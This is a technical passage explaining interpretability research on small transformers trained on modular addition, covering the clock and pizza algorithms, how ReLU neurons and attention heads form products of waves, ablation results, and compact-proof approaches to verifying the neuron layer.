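The strongest result on why networks would have such weights is a theorem by Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. The margin is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, taken for the pair where this lead is smallest. Since larger weights always increase it, the theorem fixes the total size of the weights (by a measure that adds up the cubes of the neurons' weight norms) and asks which squaring networks have the largest margin. If the network has at least 4(P − 1) neurons, all solutions have the following properties:

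- Each neuron uses a single frequency, with waves of equal size in its weights for a, b and c.
- The phases obey ψ = φa + φb.
- At least one neuron uses each of the (P − 1)/2 frequencies.

The reason is that, for each frequency, a neuron's contribution to the average lead is proportional to the product of the sizes of its three waves, multiplied by cos(φa + φb − ψ). The cosine is largest when the phase-sum rule holds. Using a single frequency also helps, because splitting the neuron's weights equally between two frequencies would reduce its total contribution by about 29%.

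The proof also shows that in a maximum-margin network, the correct answer has the same margin for every input pair (a, b). This excludes networks that use only shared phases, because their margin depends on a − b. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates the theorem when explaining why the cosine solution is exact for quadratic activations.

A network can answer every pair correctly without using waves. Morwani and colleagues give a squaring network that works as a lookup table, with two neurons for each pair and no preferred frequency, but it has a smaller margin. When training puts a very weak penalty on large weights, the best possible solutions approach the maximum margin. Gradient descent may not find these solutions, but the squaring networks that Morwani and colleagues trained for P = 71 did approach the predicted margin, and almost all of each neuron's input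 weights lay in one frequency. In ReLU networks, the main frequency accounted for only about 90% of the squared size of those weights.

Mohamadi and colleagues prove bounds on how many examples squaring networks need to generalise. Early in training, while a network still behaves like a fixed linear model of its initial features, it must see a constant fraction of all the examples to generalise well. Networks that fit the training data with suitably bounded weights can generalise from a fraction that shrinks as P grows, roughly as P^(−1/3) when the task is to choose among the P answers. These theorems explain why a network may generalise late, but they don't show that it uses Gromov's formula.

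None of these proofs covers the outputs of a trained ReLU network. He et al. prove a theorem about ReLU, but it concerns the gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights. For a neuron with a single frequency and ψ = 2φ, the gradient at that frequency strengthens the existing waves without shifting their phases. In the limit of large P, the gradient at r times that frequency is at most on the order of 1/r² as large. The theorem helps explain why ReLU neurons keep nearly clean waves during training, but the paper's formula for the logits assumes neurons that square their input.

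## What did the 2023 analysis measure about the neurons?

Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' activations, recorded for all 12,769 input pairs. They also measured how the loss changed when they replaced or deleted parts of the activations. They did both on the network with P = 113 and five key frequencies. The paper reports broadly consistent results for its other networks, which differ in depth, amount of training data and modulus.

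### Finding the sum in the activations

Almost all of the neuron-logit map consists of ten waves in c, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The logits therefore depend on only ten weighted sums of the 512 activations. For one key frequency, let U be the weighted sum that sets the amount of cos(wc) in the logits, and V the one that sets the amount of sin(wc). This frequency then adds

U cos(wc) + V sin(wc)

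to the logit of c. U and V each have their own list of 512 weights, one per neuron. Such a list is a read-out direction, and the network has ten of them. If the proposed algorithm is right, U should be a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) and V the same multiple of sin(w(a+b)), because the two terms then combine into a multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)).

To check this, Nanda and colleagues computed all ten sums for every pair and broke each one down into products of a wave in a and a wave in b. For U at k = 14, the two largest terms were

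44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

With equal coefficients, this would be an exact multiple of cos(w(a+b)). The slight inequality adds a little of cos(w(a−b)), which is the same two products added together. The expression equals

44.1 cos(w(a+b)) + 0.5 cos(w(a−b))

where 44.1 is the average of the two coefficients and 0.5 is half their difference.

The table gives the same breakdown for every key frequency. The last two columns show how much of the variance of U and V is explained by a single multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)).

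| k | Size of cos(w(a+b)) in U | Size of cos(w(a−b)) in U | Variance of U explained | Variance of V explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.1 | 0.5 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 35 | 42.2 | 1.5 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| 41 | 44.8 | 0.0 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 42 | 66.6 | 2.0 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 52 | 63.0 | 2.5 | 97.4% | 98.2% |

In a single squaring or ReLU neuron of the simple kind, the waves in a − b and a + b are the same size. In these sums, the a − b wave is at most 4% as large as the a + b wave, so the output weights cancel it almost completely. At k = 14, the a − b wave accounts for very little of the 6.8% of variance that the fit misses, because a wave of size 0.5 next to one of size 44.1 contributes only about 0.01%. The rest must lie in smaller terms that the paper doesn't list.

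This result largely follows from the fact that the network answers correctly. The reading notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* point out that a + b had to be present by the end of the network, given how well it performs. Once the map contains only ten waves in c, the logits can peak at the right answer for every pair only if the ten sums carry the angle w(a+b) in some form.

The fits also measure how evenly the network responds to different pairs with the same sum, which accuracy doesn't guarantee. If the network produced pure pizza logits, U would be |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b)), and cos(w(a+b)) alone would explain 8/π², or about 81%, of its variance. The measured values range from 93.2% to 98.2%, so this network's logits are much closer to clock logits.

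A fit to the logits supports the same conclusion. Nanda and colleagues approximated all 1.44 million logits (113 candidates for each of the 12,769 pairs) by a sum of five waves cos(w(a+b−c)), with one adjustable coefficient per key frequency. This approximation explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Replacing the real logits with it reduced the loss on held-out pairs from 2.4·10⁻⁷ to 4.7·10⁻⁸.

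### Fitting a polynomial to each neuron

The ten sums combine hundreds of activations, so they don't show what any one neuron does. Nanda and colleagues also fitted each neuron's activation separately with a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the best such polynomial explained more than 85% of the variance.

They then grouped these 433 neurons by best-fitting frequency and examined the weights connecting each group to the logits. Each group's weights contained only the cosine and sine of its own frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons whose activations vary at k = 14 add only waves of k = 14 to the logits. The network thus keeps its frequencies largely separate when it computes the logits from the neurons' activations.

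The phrase "degree-2 polynomial" leaves it unclear whether the fit includes squares such as cos²(wa), and *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model* notes that the published code lacks the part that produced this result. A replication by Balcells (2024), *Grokking Modular Addition*, helps clarify the analysis. He worked through it with material from ARENA, a training course for AI alignment engineers. His network is evidently the same one, since it has the same five key frequencies and his fits also pick out 433 neurons, 44 of them at k = 14.

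His polynomial has nine terms:

- a constant
- the cosine and sine of wa, and the cosine and sine of wb
- the four products of one of the waves in a with one of the waves in b

It has no squares. (His total variance leaves out products of waves with different frequencies, so his percentages may be slightly too high.)

In Balcells's replication, the nine terms explained between 93% and 100% of the variance of each of the 433 neurons, so any threshold between 85% and 93% would give the same count.

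### Which neurons would pass the 85% test?

A high score means that a neuron's activation follows one frequency and has a simple shape. It doesn't mean that the neuron multiplies, because four of the nine terms are single waves in a or b, which count towards the score just as the products do.

We can see how much this matters in some idealised neurons. For z = cos(wa) + cos(wb), we can split the variance that the nine terms explain into the shares from the single waves and from the products.

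| Activation | Single waves | Products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| z + 2, never negative | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| ReLU(z + 1) | 96% | 2% | 98% |
| ReLU(z) | 74% | 22% | 96% |
| \|z\| | 0% | 85% | 85% |
| z² | 0% | 80% | 80% |

A test for multiplication should rank these neurons in the opposite order. A neuron with a bias of 2 never reaches the flat part of ReLU, so it only adds, yet it scores 100%. The squaring neuron fails even though its output contains the exact product. Its missing 20% comes from the squares, which produce waves at twice the frequency, cos(2wa) and cos(2wb). Including squares in the polynomial would raise the squaring neuron's score to 100%, but the adding neuron would still pass.

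The bare ReLU neuron would not pass without its products, because its single waves explain only 74% of the variance. With a bias of 1, the single waves alone explain 96%. The algorithm uses only the cos(w(a+b)) term, which accounts for about 11% of the variance in the bare neuron. An equally large wave in a − b makes up the other half of the products' share. A neuron could even pass with a wave in a − b and none in a + b.

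The observed range of 93% to 100% includes the 96% of the bare ReLU neuron. This is equally consistent with ReLU neurons that multiply as described earlier and with neurons that have a larger bias and contribute very little to the product. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to know the size of the product terms relative to the single waves, which the percentages don't show.

### The other 79 neurons

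Balcells also recorded how often each neuron's pre-activation is positive. For the 79 neurons that fail the 85% test, it is positive almost all the time. These neurons respond to the same key frequencies as the others, but a single frequency explains each of them less well.

ReLU never clips these 79 neurons, so they only compute weighted sums of their inputs. Any products of waves in a and b in their activations must have been formed earlier, by attention. A neuron that always fires and contains one wave in a and one in b at the same frequency would score 100%, like the first row of the table, so these 79 presumably mix several frequencies.

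These neurons are of some use. Balcells first reduced the activations of the other 433 neurons to their nine terms, then removed each group of neurons in turn. The table gives the resulting losses. With all groups in place, the loss was 1.87·10⁻⁷, slightly below the unaltered network's 2.02·10⁻⁷.

| Group removed | Number of neurons | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| k = 14 | 44 | 0.0002 |
| k = 35 | 93 | 0.0005 |
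| k = 41 | 145 | 0.0019 |
| k = 42 | 87 | 0.0052 |
| k = 52 | 64 | 0.0244 |
| Always-firing neurons | 79 | 0.0000011 |

Removing the 79 neurons that always fire multiplies the loss by six, while removing the 44 neurons at k = 14 multiplies it by about a thousand. The network therefore depends mostly on the neurons that ReLU clips. But no single frequency is indispensable. The highest loss from removing one frequency is 0.0244, for k = 52, which is still far below the loss of 4.73 for a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

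Balcells doesn't establish what the always-firing neurons do. They may cancel single waves left over from the clipped neurons. Every clipped neuron passes on half of its pre-activation as a sum of single waves, and an always-firing neuron only adds, so it can supply the same waves with the opposite sign.

### Replacing and deleting parts of the activations

A fit can miss a small but important part of the activation. Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced the network's real activations with the fitted formulas, and also deleted particular components. The table lists the results.

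| What the network keeps | Loss | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.41·10⁻⁷ | 15.2 |
| The polynomials in place of the 433 neurons | 2.48·10⁻⁷ | 15.2 |
| Only the waves in a + b in each neuron | 5.54·10⁻⁸ | 16.7 |
| Only the ten read-out directions | 1.19·10⁻⁷ | 15.9 |
| Everything except the ten read-out directions | 5.27 | none |

The third column converts the loss into a difference between logits, assuming that a single wrong answer receives all of the remaining probability. For example, a loss of 2.41·10⁻⁷ means that the right answer's logit is 15.2 higher than the wrong answer's. The first four rows differ by only 1.5. In all four, the network gives the right answer a probability above 0.9999997 on average, so large percentage changes in the loss correspond to small changes in the logits.

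The pairs on which the network does worst also dominate the average loss. A pair on which the right answer leads by 10 adds about as much to the total as 150 pairs on which it leads by 15. A moderate improvement on a few of the worst pairs can therefore lower the average a lot.

Replacing the 433 neurons with their polynomials raises the loss by 3% and leaves the accuracy unchanged, so what the polynomials leave out of these neurons hardly affects the network's answer. The fits alone couldn't show this, because the unexplained variance, up to 15%, could have contained something that the logits needed. But the coefficients come from each neuron's recorded activations, so the replacement copies the neuron's output and doesn't test how the neuron produced it.

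The stricter version keeps only the parts of each polynomial that depend on a + b, deleting the single waves and the waves in a − b. This lowers the loss by 77%, even though the deleted waves make up the great majority of the variance in a bare ReLU neuron.

In an intact network, the output weights cancel most of these unwanted waves. The drop in loss suggests that the cancellation is imperfect and the remaining waves slightly reduce the correct answer's margin over the others. Nanda and colleagues take this to confirm that the network computes its logits from the trigonometric identities. The result is good evidence that the waves in a + b are the useful part of the activations, but weaker evidence about how the neurons make them, because the researchers extracted the waves from activations the neurons had already computed.

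Balcells ran a related test on the logits. When he kept only their waves in a + b, the loss fell from 2.02·10⁻⁷ to 1.05·10⁻⁹, a factor of about 190. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 77%, because Nanda and colleagues altered the activations instead.

The last two rows of the table treat the 512 activations as a single point in a space with 512 dimensions. Keeping only the ten read-out directions halves the loss, while removing them raises it to 5.27, which is worse than giving all answers equal probability. This contrast is partly expected because the neuron-logit map consists almost entirely of those ten directions, so removing them leaves the logits with almost no input. The two results confirm that the ten directions describe the map adequately, but they add little about the neurons that feed it.

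Nanda and colleagues made similar deletions in the logits, frequency by frequency. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, and removing any of the other 51 did no harm. When they removed everything outside the key frequencies at once, the loss fell by 70%, to 7.24·10⁻⁸. (Deletions of this kind also gave them restricted loss and excluded loss, two measures that they used to follow the algorithm's growth during training.)

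### Where the products come from

The measurements are strong evidence that the activations contain the products and that the logits depend on them. But they all start from the activations after ReLU, so they don't establish that the neurons do the multiplying. If attention had formed the products and the neurons had only passed them on, the ten sums would still follow cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), the polynomials would still fit, and each replacement or deletion would have much the same effect.

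In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda compared mechanistic interpretability to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. The goal is to learn the algorithm by which a network turns its inputs into "a series of intermediate things" and then an output. The 2023 analysis convincingly identifies the products as intermediate quantities but explains only part of how the network computes them. According to an appendix, the attention heads are "a natural place to perform this computation", and two of the four approximately form such products, each at a single frequency. The paper doesn't show how ReLU forms products from a neuron's input weights.

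The ARENA material that Balcells used does offer an explanation for ReLU. It approximates

ReLU(A + B cos(wa) + B cos(wb))

by the expression

α + β cos(wa) + β cos(wb) + γ cos(wa)cos(wb)

and suggests that γ is large enough to matter. Balcells writes that he didn't fully follow the argument, which the course itself admits is loose, and that he accepts it as a "small leap of faith".

The leap is small because γ can be calculated. For B = 1, it is 0.54 without a bias, 0.24 with a bias of A = 1, and zero once A reaches 2. The approximation is therefore sound for some neurons and meaningless for others, depending on the bias. The 2023 tests did not compare the γ predicted from a trained neuron's input weights with the product terms in its fitted polynomial. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* later extended the analysis with a mathematical account of what the whole layer computes.

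Balcells's replication suggests that such a comparison would show a discrepancy. He examined the four product terms in the activation of the network's first neuron, which follows k = 42. The coefficients of cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb) have opposite signs, and those of sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb) have the same sign. He notes that these signs match the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum, and takes this as a hint that the network is computing w(a+b).

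But a neuron that only adds one wave in a to one wave in b can't produce this pattern. Its pre-activation is β + p cos A + q cos B, where A is wa plus a phase and B is wb plus a phase. Replacing B with −B turns A + B into A − B but doesn't change the pre-activation, so the activation doesn't change either. The activation must therefore contain the waves in a + b and a − b in equal amounts, whatever the bias, phases and activation function. The signs that Balcells observed are possible only if the wave in a + b is larger.

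The pre-activation of at least this neuron must therefore contain something besides one wave in a and one in b. Small amounts of other frequencies could change the balance somewhat. Attention is another possible explanation, because its weights vary with a and b, so it can pass products to the neuron before the ReLU. The ten read-out sums are consistent with the attention explanation. If attention always gave a and b equal weight, the neurons would have shared phases and the network would tend towards pizza logits, but the measured sums are much closer to clock logits.

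## Does attention do some of the multiplying?

An attention head multiplies what it reads from each number by a weight, and both factors can depend on the inputs. The neurons could therefore receive products of waves in a and b that attention has already computed.

### How a head forms a product

Let v(a) be what a head would add to the stream if it gave all its weight to a. This is a list of 128 numbers, but a neuron reads only one weighted sum of them, so we can treat v(a) as a single number. Suppose the head gives a the weight

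0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb)

where α is a constant, and gives b the rest. Its output is then

(v(a) + v(b))/2 + α(cos wa − cos wb)(v(a) − v(b))

The first term is the plain sum that even attention would give. The second term contains products. If v(a) = sin wa, it expands to

α[½sin 2wa + ½sin 2wb − sin(w(a+b))]

because the mixed terms, cos wa sin wb and sin wa cos wb, add up to sin(w(a+b)) and carry a minus sign. So the head outputs −α sin(w(a+b)) before any neuron has acted, and without a wave in a − b. If v(a) = cos wa, it outputs −α cos(w(a+b)) together with an equally large wave in a − b. The minus signs do no harm, since later weights can reverse them.

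The second term also has a compact form, again for v(a) = sin wa:

−α[1 − cos(w(a−b))] sin(w(a+b))

The factor in brackets is zero when a = b, because both numbers then supply the same value and how the head divides its weight makes no difference. It is largest when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, which is where the factor for a squaring neuron with a shared phase, 1 + cos(w(a−b)), is zero. Added with equal weight, the two factors give 2 for every pair, so a network that combined them in the right proportion would have clock logits instead of pizza logits.

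The table shows this on the clock face for α = 0.25 and v(a) = sin wa. All the pairs sum to 2 o'clock.

| Pair | Weight on a | Output with even weights | Output with these weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 + 0 | 0.375 | 0.433 | 0.325 | −0.108 |
| 3 + 11 | 0.283 | 0.25 | −0.075 | −0.325 |
| 4 + 10 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.433 | −0.433 |

The pair 4 + 10, which gives zero with even weights, gets the largest correction.

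### The four heads of the 2023 network

Nanda and colleagues show in an appendix that the heads in their main network have weights of this kind. Each head has a score for every number, and it divides its weight between a and b by applying a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, to the difference between their scores. Each head's scores roughly follow a single wave, which explains 92.4% to 99.1% of their variance.

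A straight line explains 97.5% of the variance in the attention weights, even though the differences between scores run from about −5 to 5, which is wide enough to flatten the sigmoid at both ends. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with the best-fitting line, the loss fell from 2.41·10⁻⁷ to 2.12·10⁻⁷. The network therefore works at least as well without the sigmoid's curve, when attention only multiplies a difference of scores by a difference of values.

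They then fitted the weight on a with the formula

0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb)

The sine terms only shift the phase of the wave. The combined size in the table is √(α² + β²).

| Head | k | α | β | Combined size | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 0.27 | 98.5% |
| 2 | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 | 0.29 | 99.1% |
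| 3 | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 97.9% |

These swings are large enough that, for some pairs, the head reads almost entirely from one number. At a size of 0.29, the fitted weight runs from −0.09 to 1.09, slightly beyond the 0 to 1 range of a real attention weight.

A head can form a useful product at some frequency only if both its attention weights and its values vary at that frequency. Heads 0 and 2 meet this condition, with values that consist almost entirely of waves at k = 35 and k = 52 respectively. Nanda and colleagues conclude that each of these heads approximately computes a degree-2 polynomial at its own frequency.

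Heads 1 and 3 behave differently. Their values are almost the same and contain all five key frequencies, while their weights move in opposite directions. When head 1 gives a the weight A, head 3 gives it about 1 − A. Together they output

A·v(a) + (1−A)·v(b) + (1−A)·v(a) + A·v(b) = v(a) + v(b)

and the products cancel. Nanda and colleagues infer that these two heads only make the waves in the stream larger, and speculate that the penalty on large weights keeps the embedding small, so that the network needs the extra amplification. Two heads with constant weights of 0.5 would give the same sum, and the paper offers no reason why training produced two opposite waves instead.

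### The accounting by frequency

According to these findings, attention can contribute products at some of the five key frequencies but not at others. The neuron counts in the table come from Balcells's replication, and the last column shows again how well a wave in a + b fits the two read-out sums.

| k | Neurons | Heads whose weights vary at k | Products from attention | Variance explained in U, V |
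|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44 | none | none | 93.2%, 93.5% |
| 35 | 93 | 0 | yes | 96.8%, 96.5% |
| 41 | 145 | none | none | 97.0%, 97.0% |
| 42 | 87 | 1 and 3 | almost none | 96.4%, 96.4% |
| 52 | 64 | 2 | yes | 97.4%, 98.2% |

At k = 14 and k = 41, the products must arise in the neurons, apart from any that come from small waves the fits to the attention scores leave out. The same holds at k = 42 if heads 1 and 3 cancel, which they should nearly do because their coefficients differ in size by at most 0.01. These three frequencies account for 276 of the 433 single-frequency neurons, or 64%. If this is right, ReLU must do a good part of the multiplying in this network, even though attention can multiply.

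At k = 35 and k = 52, both mechanisms operate, and Nanda and colleagues did not separate their contributions. A rough estimate suggests that neither is negligible. Consider a neuron without a bias that reads only head 2, scaled so that the single waves in a and b have size 1. The head supplies a wave in a + b of size 0.59, and the x/2 half of ReLU passes on half of it, about 0.29. The neuron also produces its own wave in a + b, of size 0.27, from the single waves. The two waves generally have different phases, so they reinforce each other in some neurons and partly cancel in others. Heads 1 and 3 also add single waves at these frequencies, which increases the neuron's own share. The actual proportions depend on weights that Nanda and colleagues did not report.

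Deleting attention can't show whether it does some of the multiplying, because that also cuts the neurons off from a and b. Nanda and colleagues separately deleted the skip connection around attention, which raised the loss to 19.1. That connection carries only the embedding of "=", which never changes, so it acts as a bias for the neurons. The result fits the idea that it matters where ReLU starts clipping. But even if the neurons never clipped, removing this constant would shift the logits, which could also raise the loss.

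The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with this account. If heads 1 and 3 deliver v(a) + v(b), neurons at k = 14 and k = 41 have shared phases and should tend towards pizza logits, which would give about 81%. The measured figures are 93% to 97%, and k = 41 does as well as k = 35, where attention helps. So attention may explain the clock-like sums at two frequencies, but something else must even out the response at the others. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* examines one candidate, a weaker second frequency in each neuron's weights.

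The neuron Balcells examined raises a similar problem. Its unequal waves in a + b and a − b suggested that attention had supplied part of the product, but the neuron follows k = 42, where heads 1 and 3 almost cancel. A leftover of 0.01 would change its wave in a + b by only about 2%. So either the values of the two heads differ more than the appendix suggests, or other frequencies in the neuron's pre-activation make the waves unequal.

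In a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the post that preceded the paper, Nanda conceded that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand". The paper repeats the read-out fits for the other four networks with the same architecture, but not the head-by-head analysis of attention.

### Training without learned attention

Training networks that can't vary their attention is another way to find out what attention contributes. Zhong and colleagues compared a one-layer transformer with learned attention to one with constant attention, in which every weight is fixed at 1. Both had four heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and both were trained on 80% of the pairs for P = 59. A head with constant attention can only add, so any product has to come from the neurons.

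Both networks learned the task. Zhong and colleagues found that the learned-attention network follows the Clock algorithm, and they call it crucial that attention "can be leveraged to perform multiplication". The constant-attention network follows the Pizza algorithm, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza. When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. This is why pizza logits shrink for such pairs.

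"The Clock and the Pizza" describes the Pizza algorithm as needing only an absolute value, not multiplication. The distinction is partly a matter of naming, because the absolute value of a sum of two waves contains their product. A Pizza network also multiplies, but less evenly across input pairs.

They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

- Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients. The pizza formula depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so its gradients are identical and the measure is 100%. For the clock formula on one circle, the similarity is cos(w(a−b)), which averages to zero.
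- Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It divides the average spread of that logit among pairs with the same difference by its spread over all pairs. It is 0 if the difference determines the logit completely and close to 1 if the difference is irrelevant.

| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
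| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the three largest circles only | 91.4% | 100% |

The last row comes from an ablation in which they kept only the largest components of the embedding. With a single circle, the constant-attention network still answered 32.8% of the pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. The accuracy of the learned-attention network did not depend on a − b. (Elsewhere the paper gives 99.7% instead of 91.4% for the three main circles of the constant-attention network, perhaps because the smaller components of the embedding stayed in place.)

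Zhong and colleagues also compared the constant-attention network's logits with both formulas, one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The two formulas are strongly correlated, so even logits that matched the pizza formula exactly would score about 80% for the clock formula. The 75% is therefore not evidence that the network partly uses the clock algorithm.

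Zhong and colleagues studied the neurons more closely in another network without attention, which adds the two embeddings and has two ReLU layers. Removing the second ReLU left the accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss, so the network needed only the first. For one circle, 44 neurons in that first layer had substantial weights. Their biases were between 0.09 and 0.27, while most of their input waves had an amplitude above 1, so ReLU clipped the waves. Using the weights of all 44 neurons, they fed in a point at angle t and found that the weighted output was close to 8cos(2t + 2). The group doubles the angle, as the second harmonic of a clipped wave would. This is direct evidence that ReLU neurons can do the nonlinear step without attention.

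The comparison between the two transformers is less direct evidence about attention. It shows that networks with learned attention can produce clock logits, while networks with constant attention produce pizza logits. Zhong and colleagues did not measure how much of the product in the learned-attention network comes from its attention heads.

Attention could also help without forming any products. If one head always read a and another always read b, the neurons could shift the two waves by different angles, which is enough to produce clock logits. The fitted weights rule this out in Nanda and colleagues' network, because every head divides its attention evenly between a and b on average. Zhong and colleagues don't report their network's attention weights.

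One of their side experiments suggests that the alternative is realistic. They trained a network with one ReLU layer and no attention, and concatenated the two embeddings instead of adding them, so each neuron has separate weights for a and b. Its distance irrelevance was generally very high, like that of a clock, but its embeddings were less often circular and its logits only resembled the clock pattern, so it is not a clear example of a clock. Giving a and b different embeddings but still adding them made no such difference. This is expected if both circles lie in the same plane, because the angle between the two phases is then the same for every neuron and can't average out.

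### Between constant and learned attention

To see what happens between the two extremes, Zhong and colleagues trained transformers that mix both kinds of attention in a proportion set by the attention rate. At a rate of 1, the network keeps its learned attention, and at 0, every weight is a constant 1. At a rate r, each weight is r times the learned weight plus 1 − r.

In the formula for the head's output, the difference between the weights on a and b shrinks in proportion to r, while their sum grows from 1 to 2 − r. At r = 0.5, the products are therefore half as large and the plain sum is one and a half times as large, so the ratio of products to plain sum falls to a third of its value at r = 1. Training can offset some of this drop by making the attention scores larger, but only until the learned weights reach 0 and 1.

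In networks of width 128 (the length of the vectors in the stream), low rates gave pizzas and high rates gave clocks, with a clear transition between them. Across widths from 32 to 512, the transition moved to higher rates as the networks got wider, along an almost straight boundary. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the MLP layer gaining more neurons and longer vectors to work with, while each head still produces only one weight per number. The results were very similar with GELU in place of ReLU, and with an "=" token added, which brings the set-up closer to that of Nanda and colleagues.

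Learned attention makes a clock possible but does not guarantee one. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues obtained a pizza in a network with a width of 1,024 and an attention rate of 1. Its distance irrelevance was 0.156 and its gradient symmetricity was 99.5%. Another network with full attention developed a pizza-like pattern early in training, but the pattern gradually disappeared and the network ended up as a clock. The neurons' rougher product may be easier to learn first, though the paper shows this progression in only one training run.

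"The Clock and the Pizza" suggests that a network near the transition between the two algorithms may be a hybrid that treats some circles as clocks and others as pizzas. The 2023 network is not a simple mixture of the two. Its attention forms products at two of its five frequencies, as a hybrid's might, but its read-out sums are clock-like at all five.

These results also cover only a minority of the trained networks. Among the one-layer transformers that answered every held-out pair correctly, 34% had embeddings close enough to circles to count as circular. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of the remaining networks to later work. Some of those networks place the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

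### A replication that favours attention

Welch Labs' *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025) is a video explaining grokking, with code based on notebooks by Nanda and on the ARENA course. According to a copy of the video's description, its technical notes report "strong product terms" in the output of the attention layer. The notes' author accepts that ReLU could approximate the products, but found more evidence that attention forms them than that the neurons do.

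The note gives no measurements and doesn't describe how the author looked for products in either place. Its network also uses P = 113 but is apparently not the one from 2023, since one of its frequencies is k = 4, which is not a key frequency of Nanda and colleagues' main network or of their four repeat runs. Attention's share of the multiplication may well differ between networks, as it does between frequencies within one network.

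Products from attention are also easier to find than products from ReLU. They are already in the residual stream before the neurons act, so decomposing the attention output into Fourier terms is enough to reveal them. Finding ReLU's products requires comparing each neuron's pre-activation with its activation and subtracting the products attention had already computed. Someone who used the same tools on both would probably see attention's contribution first. The note therefore supports the finding that some heads multiply, but it is weak evidence that the neurons don't.

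## Can the neuron layer be explained without running it on every input?

The measurements so far describe the neurons' inputs and outputs. Yip and colleagues object that this treats the MLP layer as a black box, even in networks that researchers consider well understood. In December 2024, they extended their workshop paper *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* and set out to derive the layer's output from its weights.

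Zhong and colleagues traced 44 neurons from input to output by evaluating them at every input, so their description of the layer is no shorter than the layer itself. Gromov had a short formula, but it applies to neurons that square their input. In his trained networks, he found both that the weights have roughly one frequency each and that the phase-sum rule holds, so Yip and colleagues are too harsh when they say he showed only the first.

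### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Yip and colleagues want an explanation that anyone can check with little computation. With P = 59, there are 3,481 input pairs. For each pair, 512 neurons take weighted sums of 128 numbers, which requires 65,536 multiplications, or 228 million for all the pairs. They are aiming for a check whose number of steps is proportional to the number of weights plus the number of input pairs, or roughly 69,000 steps. No complete check could take much less computation, because it has to read every weight at least once.

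This standard comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which turns an explanation into a guarantee, for example that a network answers at least 95% of inputs correctly. A program computes the guaranteed figure from the weights, and a written proof shows that the figure is valid for any weights. The amount of computation the program needs counts as the length of the proof. Where the explanation leaves something unspecified, the program has to use the worst case, so a vague explanation gives a weak guarantee.

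Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but requires the full computation, while doing nothing proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%. A good explanation should do better than a compromise between these two. Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running every input takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that uses the structure of the attention head takes about 2²⁵ operations and guarantees 95.3%, and a shorter proof takes 2²¹ and guarantees 70.2%. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for judging interpretability research, notes that the method optimises directly for both accuracy and simplicity.

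Those transformers had attention but no MLP layer. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross said that the nonlinear parts of a network seem to be the hardest to compress. Modular addition is a natural next case because its MLP layer is small and its inputs and outputs are already known. Running the network on all 3,481 inputs takes almost no time, so nobody needs a proof to guarantee its behavior, and the proof serves only to test the explanation.

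### Phases in a network with constant attention

Yip and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers from different random seeds, each on 80% of the pairs. Every attention head gives each token a constant weight of ½, so only the 512 ReLU neurons in each network can form products, as in the constant-attention network of Zhong and colleagues. They studied one network in detail. Its output is correct for every pair, and its key frequencies are 12, 18, 21 and 22.

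They rewrote each neuron's weights as waves with a size and a phase, instead of separate amounts of cosine and sine. This form made three regularities visible:

- Each neuron has one main frequency, and it is almost always the same in the input and output weights. For most neurons it explains more than 96% of the variance of the pre-activation and more than 98% of the variance of the output weights.
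- The output phase is twice the input phase. At k = 12, a straight line with this slope explains more than 99% of the variance.
- The input phases are spread roughly uniformly around the circle.

The doubling is the phase-sum rule for a shared phase, ψ = 2φ.

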